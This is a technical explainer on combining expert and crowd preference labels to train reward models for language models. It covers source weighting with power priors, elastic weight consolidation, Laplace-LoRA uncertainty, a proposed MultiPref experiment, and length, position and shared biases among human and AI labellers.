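RGPO uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods, which adjust the language model itself (the policy) to favour preferred responses, without training a reward model. Its results therefore show how well the trained models answer questions, and only indirectly how well RGPO recovers the target preference.

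Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two language models, using three training methods and two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores and lowered the other four by at most 1.1 points. Fifteen of the increases were statistically significant. The largest gains came where ordinary training had done harm. On HelpSteer2, one method cut a Llama model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below its rate without preference training.

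They also tested the two parts of RGPO separately, using DPO on MultiPref. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of test questions, and length control corrects for a bias towards long answers:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | With length control | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 39.51% | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Weighting only | 38.97% | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Reliability estimation only | 40.13% | 37.48% | 45.40% |
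| Both | 40.74% | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the benefit comes from estimating reliability. Weighting alone lowers two of the three scores, though it helps a little when added to corrected labels. Part of the benefit may come from dropping hard comparisons, because the reliability step raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Simply removing labels that people marked as unsure or as guesses raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.20%, a gain about half as large as RGPO's.

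These differences are small compared with the effect of one arbitrary setting, how steeply the weight rises with agreement. When Huang and colleagues varied it, the length-controlled score moved up and down between 36.07% and 39.08%, a range wider than RGPO's whole gain over plain DPO. Most of the MultiPref labellers with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few comparisons, so their scores reflect a lack of data more than poor work. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers, so RGPO treated all labels in the same position in a record as coming from one person.

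### When nobody else labels the same pair

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. These users know what they wanted from their own prompts, but no one else labels the same pair, and the developer can't insert items with known answers into a private conversation. Cai and Li work around this by taking the two responses from different models, one known to be stronger. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's response more often than someone who clicks at random.

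If the stronger model wins a share μ of careful comparisons, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

This is the flip form with η = 1 − 2e. For example, if μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, η is 0.12/0.24, or 0.5. Only the product of η and μ − ½ affects the votes, so the developer has to estimate μ from other data. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. With 30 such labels, μ has a standard error of 0.08, and the user's η could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.75. But an error in a μ that applies to everyone doesn't change the ranking of users, which is enough to decide whose labels to keep.

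The method works better when the gap between the models is wide. After 50 comparisons, the standard error of η is about 0.29 when μ is 0.74 and 0.14 when μ is 0.98. In Cai and Li's simulations, a language model trained on all the labels beat its starting version 58% to 67% of the time, depending on the prompts and the mix of users. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised these rates by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, filtering users this way didn't help.

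Cai and Li simulated attentive users with a reward model and inattentive users with random choices, so the simulated users behaved exactly as the formula assumes, but real users may not. Someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would remove this minority preference along with the careless clicks.

### Good at tone, guessing at tax law

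Each of these methods gives a labeller the same error rates on every subject. Liu, Shi and Sun point out this limitation in the rationality form, whose β stays the same in all contexts. Cai and Li acknowledge it too, and expect people to pay less attention when responses are long. Ghafouri and colleagues found that labellers' inconsistency in rating AI responses varied by domain.

Suppose a crowd judges tone correctly 90% of the time and tax law 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If half the comparisons concern each subject, its overall accuracy is 70%, and a method with one reliability per worker multiplies the odds by 2.3 (0.7/0.3) for every vote. The correct factor is 9 for a vote on tone and 1 for a vote on tax. Under this method, three crowd votes for the same wrong tax answer would multiply the odds by 12.7 and outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time, whose vote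 multiplies them by 9. A single source weight has the same defect because it discounts the crowd's votes on both subjects equally.

Allowing for difficulty solves only part of the problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, which gives each labeller an ability and each item a difficulty. That difficulty is the same for everyone, so the model can't represent a tax lawyer and a copywriter who each struggle with questions the other finds easy.

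The direct solution is to estimate the crowd's reliability separately for each subject, but this uses up expert labels quickly. With forty expert labels per subject, as in the earlier example, an estimated accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is enough to distinguish 90% from 50% but not 70% from 75%. A hierarchical model makes better use of the same labels by pulling each subject's estimate towards the crowd's average accuracy across subjects. For example, suppose accuracy typically varies between subjects by 10 points around an average of 70%. If the crowd matched the experts on 20 of 40 comparisons in one subject, the model would estimate its accuracy there at about 57%.

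## How can a power prior be used with a neural reward model?

A developer can add a fixed source weight to a neural reward model by changing a line of training code. Unlike an error model, a fixed weight adds no parameters to estimate. Learning the weight and measuring the width of the posterior are much harder in a network with billions of parameters, and both require approximations.

### The weighted loss

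Training usually finds one setting of the parameters, not a whole posterior distribution. Because log-loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, the most probable setting under a power prior is the one that minimises

total loss = sum of expert log-losses + a × sum of crowd log-losses − log π₀(θ)

The last term is a regulariser, which penalises implausible parameter values. For example, if π₀ is a normal distribution centred on the pretrained language model's parameters, the penalty grows with the squared distance from them.

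With 2,000 expert labels and 200,000 crowd labels, a weight of 0.01 gives each source a total weight of 2,000. But training code often averages losses instead of adding them up. If it averages the n expert losses and the m crowd losses separately, then multiplies the crowd's average by a coefficient c, the source weight is

a = c × n/m

A coefficient of 1 gives a weight of 0.01 rather than full pooling, which requires a coefficient of 100. A developer who mistakes c for the source weight and sets it to 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0001, so the whole crowd counts as 20 labels.

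The weight also changes when the datasets grow. If the developer doubles the number of expert labels and leaves c alone, each crowd label counts for twice as much relative to an expert label, although the crowd's bias is the same. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use an objective of this kind. They combine the average loss on preference labels with the average loss on labels that mark whether a response passes a quality threshold, using a coefficient λ. That is a reasonable way to balance two kinds of label, but λ is not a weight per label. Averaging also strengthens the regulariser if the code divides only the label losses. Dividing them by 2,000, for example, makes the penalty 2,000 times stronger relative to the labels.

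### Weighting labels or sampling them

Developers train a neural reward model on small batches of labels, adjusting its parameters after each batch. A batch of 256 labels drawn at random from all 202,000 contains 2.5 expert labels on average, and about 8% of batches contain none. When each crowd label has a weight of 0.01, those two or three expert labels carry about half the batch's total weight, so each adjustment depends heavily on which expert labels were drawn.

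The developer could instead fill half of every batch with expert labels and count all 256 equally. On average this moves the parameters in the same direction, so it also amounts to a source weight of 0.01. The adjustments are much less noisy, but the model sees every expert label 100 times for each pass over the crowd's labels. Mixtures of the two approaches give the same source weight:

| Expert share of each batch | Weight on each crowd label in the batch | Times each expert label appears per pass over the crowd | Equally weighted labels with the same noise |
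|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (random draw) | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 11 | 92 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 256 |

The last column assumes that individual labels have effects of similar size.

Repeating the expert labels can cause overfitting, because a large network can memorise them, including any mistakes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this after only a few passes. Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models trained on MultiPref were more accurate on held-out MultiPref labels after two passes than after three. Three passes gave better results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, mostly because the models improved at spotting off-topic answers. The training repeated the whole dataset, not a small part of it, so the result is only a rough guide to the effect of repeating 2,000 labels 100 times.

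Weighting doesn't remove the risk, because each expert label in a randomly drawn batch has about 50 times the influence of a label in an evenly weighted batch, so even one appearance can change the parameters a lot. It is sensible to start with a 10% share and stop training once the loss on held-out expert labels begins to rise.

### Training on the crowd first

The weighted loss requires the developer to process the crowd's labels again for every new weight and every new batch of expert labels. A two-stage version avoids this. The developer first trains on the crowd alone, which gives a solution θc, and then trains on the expert labels with a penalty for moving away from it:

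sum of expert log-losses + (a/2) × (θ − θc)ᵀ H (θ − θc)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total crowd loss at θc, which describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The slope is zero at a minimum, so this curvature gives a good approximation to the loss nearby. Multiplying H by a discounts the crowd labels.

In the earlier example, 28 of 40 expert labels and 900 of 2,000 crowd labels favoured the shorter answer. The crowd's fitted score difference is −0.20, where the crowd loss has a curvature of 2,000 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 495. At a weight of 0.02, the two-stage version and the weighted loss without a regulariser both give a fitted preference of 57.5% for the shorter answer.

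For a large network, H is too big to store, since its size is the square of the number of parameters. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, faced the same problem when they tried to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), keeps only the diagonal of H, which has one number per parameter, and estimates these numbers from the squared slopes of the log-likelihood. When they trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, it never learned to play more than one without the EWC penalty, but it learned several with it. In a simpler test, a penalty of equal strength on every parameter worked badly because it kept the network from learning much about new tasks.

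EWC's coefficient λ corresponds to the power prior's source weight a, but the two are equal only if the curvature is a sum over labels. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), which applies EWC to image classifiers, averages the squared slopes over a subset of the training data and finds 200 examples sufficient. With an average, a has to be multiplied by the number of crowd labels. For 200,000 crowd labels and 2,000 expert labels, a source weight of 0.01 then corresponds to a λ of 2,000 if the developer adds up the expert losses, or 1 if the developer averages them.

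The published method closest to the two-stage power prior comes from image recognition. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) fitted a normal distribution to the parameters of a network trained on one large image collection, multiplied its covariance by a factor of at least 1, and used the result as a prior for a smaller collection. Multiplying a normal distribution's covariance by 100 is the same as raising its density to the power 0.01, so their factor is 1/a. They chose it by testing on held-out images from the smaller collection. Accuracy suffered much more when the factor was too small, meaning the source weight was too high, than when it was too large. This matches Reznik's calculation that a weight ten times too high does more harm than one ten times too low.

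They also found that a purely diagonal covariance, as in EWC, performed much worse than one that included a few of the directions in which parameters vary together. This is a reason to be wary of the diagonal penalty, even though it requires the least computation.

Many developers reduce the computing resources needed for training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained parameters and adds to each matrix a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices. At a rank of 8, a matrix with 16.8 million entries needs only about 65,500 trainable numbers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, combined LoRA with EWC on a series of ten image tasks. Final accuracy was 83.0% with no penalty, 86.4% with a separate penalty on each thin matrix and 87.9% with a penalty on their product. The product is what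 changes the network's behaviour, so a developer who uses LoRA for a reward model should probably penalise the product too.

### When the approximation breaks

The quadratic penalty is accurate only near θc. Suppose 99% of 2,000 crowd labels but only 10% of 40 expert labels favour response A. At a weight of 0.02, the weighted loss gives A a fitted preference of 54.5%, while the two-stage version gives 16%. Near-unanimous labels produce little curvature (about 20 here, compared with 495 before), because moving the prediction from 99% to 98% barely changes the loss. The penalty uses this low curvature everywhere, but the true crowd loss rises steeply as the prediction falls towards 10%. The approximation can therefore discard most of the crowd's influence where the two groups conflict.

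It also assumes that the first stage reached a minimum. Developers often stop training a reward model after one or two passes over the data to avoid overfitting, so the crowd loss may still have a slope that the formula leaves out.

If the developer trains on crowd pool 1 and then on crowd pool 2, the second solution already reflects both. Huszár (2017) points out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that keeping a separate penalty for each stage can then count the earlier data twice. A single penalty around the latest solution, using the sum of the pools' discounted curvatures, avoids this. Training on all the crowd pools together, each with its own weight, is simpler.

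Some developers train in two stages without any penalty, which is an obvious baseline for a power prior to beat. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference-model pretraining, in which Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons derived from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on its own preference labels. The large, loosely relevant source supplied a starting point, and its remaining influence depended on the learning rate and the length of the second stage rather than on an explicit source weight. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues note that a starting point should in theory have no effect on a fully optimised model, unless the loss has several minima. In practice, training stops early and large networks have many solutions that fit equally well, so the first stage does affect the final model.

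### Choosing the weight without Z(a)

Training the weight a alongside the model's other parameters fails with the weighted loss, because that loss leaves out the normalising constant Z(a). Lowering a always reduces the total loss, so training would push a to zero however good the crowd is.

Including Z(a) would correct this, but it is an integral over every possible setting of the network. Ye and colleagues calculate it for smaller models from the identity

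log Z(a) = ∫₀ᵃ E_t[log L(θ | crowd)] dt

where E_t is the average over the power prior with weight t. They draw samples of θ at a series of weights, placing more of them near zero, where log Z(a) is least like a straight line. For a large network, each sample could require a training run of its own. Ten samples at each of twenty weights would mean fitting 200 networks to the crowd's labels before using any from the experts.

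A normal approximation gives a shortcut when only the final layer is being fitted:

log Z(a) ≈ constant − a × (crowd loss at θc) − (d/2) × log a

Here d is the number of coefficients. With 4,096 coefficients and 200,000 crowd labels, the formula may be accurate enough to learn the weight, except at weights so low that the crowd counts as few labels. It is useless for a whole network because d then includes every parameter, and most of them have almost no effect on the crowd loss.

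For a full network, the practical substitute is to train a model at each of several fixed weights and keep the one that best predicts held-out expert labels. The weights can be spaced by a factor of about three, since moderate errors in the weight do little harm. In the two-stage version, the developer runs the compute-heavy crowd training only once. This approach doesn't measure uncertainty about the weight itself, but the developer can recover some of that information by comparing the trained models. If models trained with two plausible weights rank a pair of responses differently, that pair is a good one to send to an expert.

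### Keeping track of uncertainty

A trained reward model gives each response a single score, with no indication of whether it learned from thousands of relevant labels or from none. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) use Laplace-LoRA to estimate some of this uncertainty. After training a reward model with LoRA in the usual way, they approximate the posterior for the LoRA parameters as a normal distribution centred on the trained values, with covariance equal to the inverse of the total loss's curvature. They use this distribution to calculate a variance for each response's score, which tends to be larger for responses unlike those in the training data.

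The adjusted score is the original score minus a constant k times either its variance or its standard deviation. Suppose response A scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B scores 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the penalty uses the standard deviation and k = 1, the adjusted scores are 1.8 and 1.5, so A now ranks above B.

In their tests, Yang and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as a stand-in for the true judge. They trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 million parameters, on the larger model's labels for pairs of responses. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 12,500 responses from a language model and used the small reward model to pick the best from increasingly large sets of them. As the sets grew, the ordinary small model's picks first improved and then got worse, as scored by the larger model.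 The uncertainty penalty considerably reduced this decline. Averaging several separately trained reward models also helped, and combining the average with Laplace-LoRA worked better still. They report a similar benefit when training a language model by reinforcement learning.

These experiments used a single, artificial source of labels, but the method fits naturally with a power prior. The curvature of the weighted loss is the curvature from the expert labels, plus a times the curvature from the crowd labels, plus the regulariser's curvature. If only crowd workers have judged a certain type of response, a weight of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of its score up to ten times as large as full weight would. The penalty would then steer training away from responses whose high scores depend only on discounted labels. However, the variance reflects how much information the labels carry, so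 it would not reveal whether those labels were biased.

### Sharing only part of the model

A developer may trust the crowd about most things but not, for example, about length. Partial borrowing handles this by sharing some parameters between the sources and keeping others separate. Ye and colleagues give the general form, in which the crowd's discounted likelihood informs only the shared parameters.

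In a reward model, the simplest version adds a crowd-specific term for a known bias:

P(crowd worker prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β × (length of A − length of B))

The experts' formula leaves out the last term, so β captures the crowd's extra preference for long answers and the shared score r no longer has to account for it. The term has to depend on something that differs between the two responses, such as their length or which one the worker saw first, because a constant added to every crowd score would cancel when the two scores are subtracted.

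Suppose the shorter and longer answers in the running example always differ by the same number of words. The experts' log-odds for the shorter answer are 0.85 and the crowd's are −0.20, so length lowers the crowd's log-odds by 1.05. If 60% of the crowd chose the shorter answer in a new pair with the same difference in length, the model would add 1.05 back to the crowd's log-odds and estimate the target preference at 81%. This correction relies on only 40 expert labels, and moving it one standard error either way gives a range from about 75% to 86%. The calculation also assumes that length explains the whole gap between the groups.

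Giving each source its own final layer, or head, is more flexible. Both heads use the same internal features, which the crowd's many labels help to train, but only the expert head produces the score. Neural network researchers have separated parameters in this way before. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave each Atari game its own bias terms, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues applied their informative prior only to the shared features, with a vague prior for each new head. An expert head with 4,096 coefficients would be hard to learn from 2,000 labels, so a developer would probably need to penalise differences between the two heads.

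### Has anyone tried it?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a reward model with a power prior over expert and crowd labels. Several come close:

- *Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrains a reward model with a separate weight for each training pair. It chooses the weights by estimating how each pair affects the model's performance on parts of a benchmark. The aim is to stop the model relying on surface cues, and the weights have nothing to do with who supplied the label.
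- *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses old preference labels from a rater of unknown competence to give a learning algorithm a head start. It models the rater's competence instead of discounting the labels.
- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests Bayesian reward models on simulated control tasks. None of its methods predicted real crowd labels well, and it leaves learning from several annotators to future work.

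There is therefore no direct evidence that a power prior improves a reward model.

### A fair test

MultiPref would be a good place to look for that evidence, because each pair has two labels from experts and two from ordinary crowd workers. It contains about 10,000 pairs and 5,323 prompts. Existing studies have mostly ignored which group each label came from. Zhang and colleagues trained on the majority vote or on all the labels alike, and Fang and colleagues used the share of all labellers who preferred each response.

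The researchers would first set aside 1,000 prompts, with about 1,900 pairs, for the final test, which would use only expert labels. The remaining pairs have about 16,000 crowd labels. To imitate a shortage of expert labels, the researchers would keep only 160 of them in one version of the experiment and 1,600 in another. The labels used to choose the source weight should come from this limited set, since a real developer would have no others.

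They would then compare reward models trained on:

- the expert labels alone
- the crowd labels alone
- both with full pooling
- both with a range of source weights
- the crowd labels first and then the expert labels, with and without the quadratic penalty
- both with an error model such as Crowd-BT.

Each method should get the same base model and the same amount of tuning. The main measure should be log-loss on the held-out expert labels. Accuracy changes only when a model reverses its ranking of a pair, so it would miss much of a source weight's effect. It is also imprecise, since an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 2 percentage points with 500 test pairs, the number Zhang and colleagues used, and 1 point with 1,900. The differences between methods may be small, so the researchers should repeat the experiment many times. Kaufmann and colleagues used 30 different splits of MultiPref,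 and an improvement of 0.6 points on RewardBench 2 was still not statistically significant.

The comparison also needs a control in which the researchers shuffle the "expert" and "crowd" tags within each pair. If discounting the labels now tagged "crowd" helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from expertise. Similarly, Kaufmann and colleagues' method uses information about how strong each preference is, but it beat three passes of ordinary training on held-out MultiPref labels even when they replaced that information with random rankings.

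MultiPref may be too easy a test. Its experts are among the 227 crowd workers who labelled the dataset, so the two groups may differ less than pharmacists and the general public do. If their preferences are nearly the same, the best weight will be close to 1 and a power prior will do no better than pooling. The researchers could add a version in which they corrupt the crowd's labels, for example by switching a known fraction of them to the longer response. Knowing the size of the bias, they could check whether the chosen weight falls as the bias grows.

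## What happens when labellers share a bias?

The methods so far treat labels as independent and assume experts are unbiased. A shared bias can break either assumption. Within one pool, it makes the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. Across pools, it can lead experts and crowd to the same wrong answer, and their agreement then makes the developer more confident in that answer.

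### A thousand labels worth twenty

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the independence assumption to a common interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, in which labels vary because each labeller has a personal bias. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if those biases are independent. But labellers who read the same instructions, or who are all impressed by long answers, share biases.

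Suppose m labels on one question each have variance s², and any two have correlation r. The variance of their total is m × s² for the labels themselves, plus m(m − 1) × r × s² for the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

s² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

The average of n independent labels has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the survey correction for effective sample size mentioned earlier:

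n = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.05 between labels, 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. Ten thousand would also be equivalent to about 20, because the effective number of labels can't exceed 1/r. An ordinary likelihood treats all 1,000 as independent, so it gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points on an even split when the true figure is about 11.

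If the whole crowd typically leans 11 percentage points one way or the other on each question, the resulting correlation is only 0.05. Most preference datasets have only a few labels per pair, which limits the damage on any single pair, but a reward model learns from many pairs. If workers share a preference for longer answers, their labels on all pairs with a longer and a shorter answer partly repeat the same judgement about length.

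A source weight of 0.02 would correct the count for the 1,000 labels, but choosing it requires knowing r. A developer who guessed that r was 0.01 instead of 0.05 would use a weight of 0.09 and count the labels as 91. The developer can't estimate r from the votes on one question, because a 68% majority could come from independent judgments or a shared bias. Vote shares across many questions aren't enough either, because they also vary with the target preference. Estimating r requires questions with known answers. Even then, one weight won't suit every question, because when r is 0.05 the right weight is 0.91 for a question with three labels and 0.02 for one with a thousand.

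### When the experts make the same mistake

Correcting for correlation within the crowd does not fix a mistake that the experts and the crowd share. Suppose the target preference between two answers is evenly split, but one answer appeals to both groups for the wrong reason. It wins 28 of 40 expert labels (70%) and 1,360 of 2,000 crowd labels (68%). The observed gap between the groups is 2 points, so the formula for the best weight gives 0.24.

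| Weight on each crowd label | Crowd counts as | Estimated preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 labels | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 20 labels | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| 0.24 | 476 labels | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| 1 | 2,000 labels | 0.68 | 0.66 to 0.70 |

No weight brings the estimate near the true value of 0.50, because every weighted average lies between 0.68 and 0.70. Borrowing from the crowd also narrows the interval around the biased estimate, so the true value is about 3 standard errors from the experts-only estimate but about 9 from the estimate at the chosen weight.

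A learned weight can't detect a shared bias. The experts' average preference can be written as p + g and the crowd's as p + g + b, where p is the target preference, g is the shared bias and b is the crowd's additional bias. The labels can determine p + g and b, but not p and g separately. Every method of learning a weight responds to b. Held-out expert labels don't help, because they also contain g, so a model that has learned the bias predicts them better. Four thousand more expert labels would only make the estimate of the 70% more precise.

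### Do experts have the crowd's biases?

Length is the best-studied candidate for a shared bias, and it affects some experts. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising attorneys to compare AI-written drafts for 30 legal tasks. They had prompted the AI to write at three levels of quality, and the better draft was almost always longer. They then reversed the length gap by having the weaker drafts rewritten to be longer than the better ones by about the same number of words. Twelve attorneys compared 300 of these pairs again. Their preference for the better draft fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 points (95% interval 11 to 41).

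If length helped the better draft before the change as much as it hurt it afterwards, the attorneys would choose the better draft 57% of the time at equal length, and about two-thirds of its original lead over 50% would be associated with length. Yang, Chen and colleagues caution that some of the preference for longer drafts may be sound judgement, since the rewritten drafts may contain more useful analysis.

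Other recent studies also found a preference for longer responses, to varying degrees. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, found that its human annotators chose the longer response most often in Hindi, in 85.6% of relevance comparisons. Across the study, AI judges favoured length by an average of 4.7 points more than people did. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in AI judges' rankings in one of its two datasets. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred clinical answers were longer, and that preference was negatively associated with safety-critical qualities. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found hardly any length difference in its human preference data, where chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

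Flattery also influences labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. Experts may not be a reliable check on this. The clinically trained raters in Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support agreed only moderately about which replies endorsed the user's account.

Evidence on confident tone and persuasive errors comes mainly from AI judges. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to answers. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, chose the embellished version in every pair with equal content, though it marked down obvious padding. The paper also tested the model on one set of answer pairs from the LLMBar benchmark that included bad answers designed to look attractive. The longer answer was correct in 13% of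 these pairs, but the model chose it in 40%. Stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed little or no bias towards elaboration, although the samples were small.

It is unclear how well human experts would resist errors that are stated confidently. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs interact should notice when an answer wrongly says they are safe to combine, however smoothly it is written. But with only two minutes, the pharmacist may judge a long answer that cites an unfamiliar trial by its tone, as a crowd worker would.

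### Labellers who consult the same AI

Experts and crowd workers can also pick up the same errors by asking the same chatbot. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured this among preference labellers, but a simple model gives a rough estimate of the risk.

Suppose that each worker copies the same AI's answer with probability c and otherwise judges independently, and that the AI is wrong as often as the workers are. Two workers' errors are then linked only when both copy, so the correlation r between their errors is c². If 30% of labels are copied, r is 0.09, and 1,000 labels on one question are as informative as 11 independent labels.

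The accuracy of a majority vote can drop abruptly when workers copy the same AI. If each worker is right 70% of the time and they answer independently, the majority of a large crowd is almost always right. If 30% of them copy the AI, only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of workers choose the right answer when the AI is wrong, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is then right only as often as the AI, which is 70% of the time. A more accurate AI would improve the individual labels, but the majority would still repeat the AI's remaining errors. If the experts also consult the AI, those errors become part of g.

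Using different AI systems helps less than one might expect. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, November 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on replies to hateful posts. OLMo 2 32B agreed best with human experts overall, but when it compared pairs of replies to the same post, its average kappa was 0.39 with the other models and only 0.11 with the experts. In the most extreme case, its kappa was 0.76 with another model and 0.21 with the experts.

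This is strong evidence that agreement among these models is a poor predictor of agreement with experts, but weaker evidence that the models share mistakes. The experts scored replies one at a time, and the researchers turned those scores into comparisons, about half of which were ties. Models that rarely choose a tie would agree more with one another for that reason alone. The models are also well behind the current best models.

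Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors more directly. Nine AI judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39, so by the formula for effective sample size, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

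*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 AI judge configurations provided about as much information as 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so two workers who consult chatbots from different companies may still get many of the same wrong answers.

### Biases that a change of order removes

Some shared biases are easy to remove because they depend on how the developer presents a comparison. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first response on every criterion and in every language. If the developer puts each response first in half of the comparisons, this bias helps both responses equally.

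Randomising the order of responses leaves a smaller distortion. When some votes go to whichever response came first, the average preference moves towards 50%, so a judge who notices quality looks insensitive to it. *OSCAR* (2026) calculates that, for responses of nearly equal quality, the fitted score difference is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the rate at which a judge picks a response when it comes first minus the rate when it comes second. If the first of two equal responses wins 80% of the time, D is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the difference shrinks to 64% of its true size.

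Adding a position term to the model corrects the shrinkage. The developer can estimate this term from the labels because the same pair appears in both orders. With a balanced design, the term's exact form is unimportant. When *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) replaced one shared position term with a separate term for each quality being judged, the typical score moved by only 1% of the scores' spread.

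Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a bias towards longer ones, because the longer answer is longer in either position. Xu and colleagues measured what share of the best answers each method found when five AI judges were biased towards elaborate answers. A majority vote over both orders found 61%, the same as ignoring position.

### Bias terms for known features

When labellers respond to something the developer can name, a bias term can represent it. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, introduced FactorBT, which assumes that a worker sometimes judges on merit and sometimes reacts to an irrelevant feature:

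P(worker prefers A) = q × σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − q) × σ(v × x)

Here q is the probability that the worker judges on merit. The feature x might be 1 if A is on the left and −1 if A is on the right, and v is how strongly the worker reacts to it. A worker who judges on merit 75% of the time, and otherwise picks the left side 90% of the time, will choose the left of two equally good answers in 60% of comparisons. Crowd-BT does not model this habit, so it would treat someone who always picks the left side as guessing and learn nothing from their labels.

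The researchers tested FactorBT on comparisons of which passage was harder to read, adding simulated workers who always chose the first passage. It stayed accurate even when these workers were as numerous as the real ones, while the other methods became less accurate. In another test, workers on a platform owned by the search company Yandex compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth. Some could recognise Yandex's design and favoured it, but FactorBT and plain Bradley–Terry both still ranked Google's page higher. In a third test, with some simulated workers biased towards the left-hand option and others towards Yandex, Crowd-BT was more stable than FactorBT, although it models neither bias.

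BARP, which stands for Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons, instead adds the bias to the score difference. In the formula that Shejole and colleagues give, a worker prefers A with probability

σ(r_A − r_B + t × (g_A − g_B))

where g is 1 for items in a named group and 0 for all others, and t is the worker's lean towards that group. If the group is long answers, BARP can find that one worker favours them more than another does. It can't find how much all the workers favour them. Adding 0.5 to every worker's t and subtracting 0.5 from every long answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. To settle on an answer, BARP needs an outside assumption, such as that long and short answers are equally good on average.

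A crowd-specific length term, like the one in partial borrowing, has the same limitation. In the example where 70% of experts and 68% of the crowd make the same mistake, it would capture the crowd's slightly weaker preference for length, but the shared error would stay in the reward score.

### Why more comparisons don't help

Xu and colleagues prove this limit for any fixed feature of a response. Suppose the labels put long answers 1 point above short ones. The long answers may be 1 point better, equally good with a length bias of 1, or half a point better with a bias of 0.5. If every response has its own score, all three explanations predict the same votes on every possible comparison. A neural reward model has the same problem, because a network that can detect length can add any multiple of it to the score.

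They checked the proof on 48 sets of AI judgements by changing the length coefficient by up to 1 in either direction and refitting the scores. The log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places every time, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The software still returns a coefficient, but the prior determines its value, and any part of the apparent quality that correlates with length is counted as bias.

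That guess is sometimes right. On test questions where Xu and colleagues had made length irrelevant, the five biased judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers after the correction. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the correction lowered the share of best answers found from 52% to 43%. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar drawback in reward models, where two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards other biases.

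The proof doesn't cover FactorBT, because FactorBT mixes two kinds of choice instead of adding a term to the score. It relies on the assumed shape of its formula to separate merit from a shared bias, and that shape may not match how people choose.

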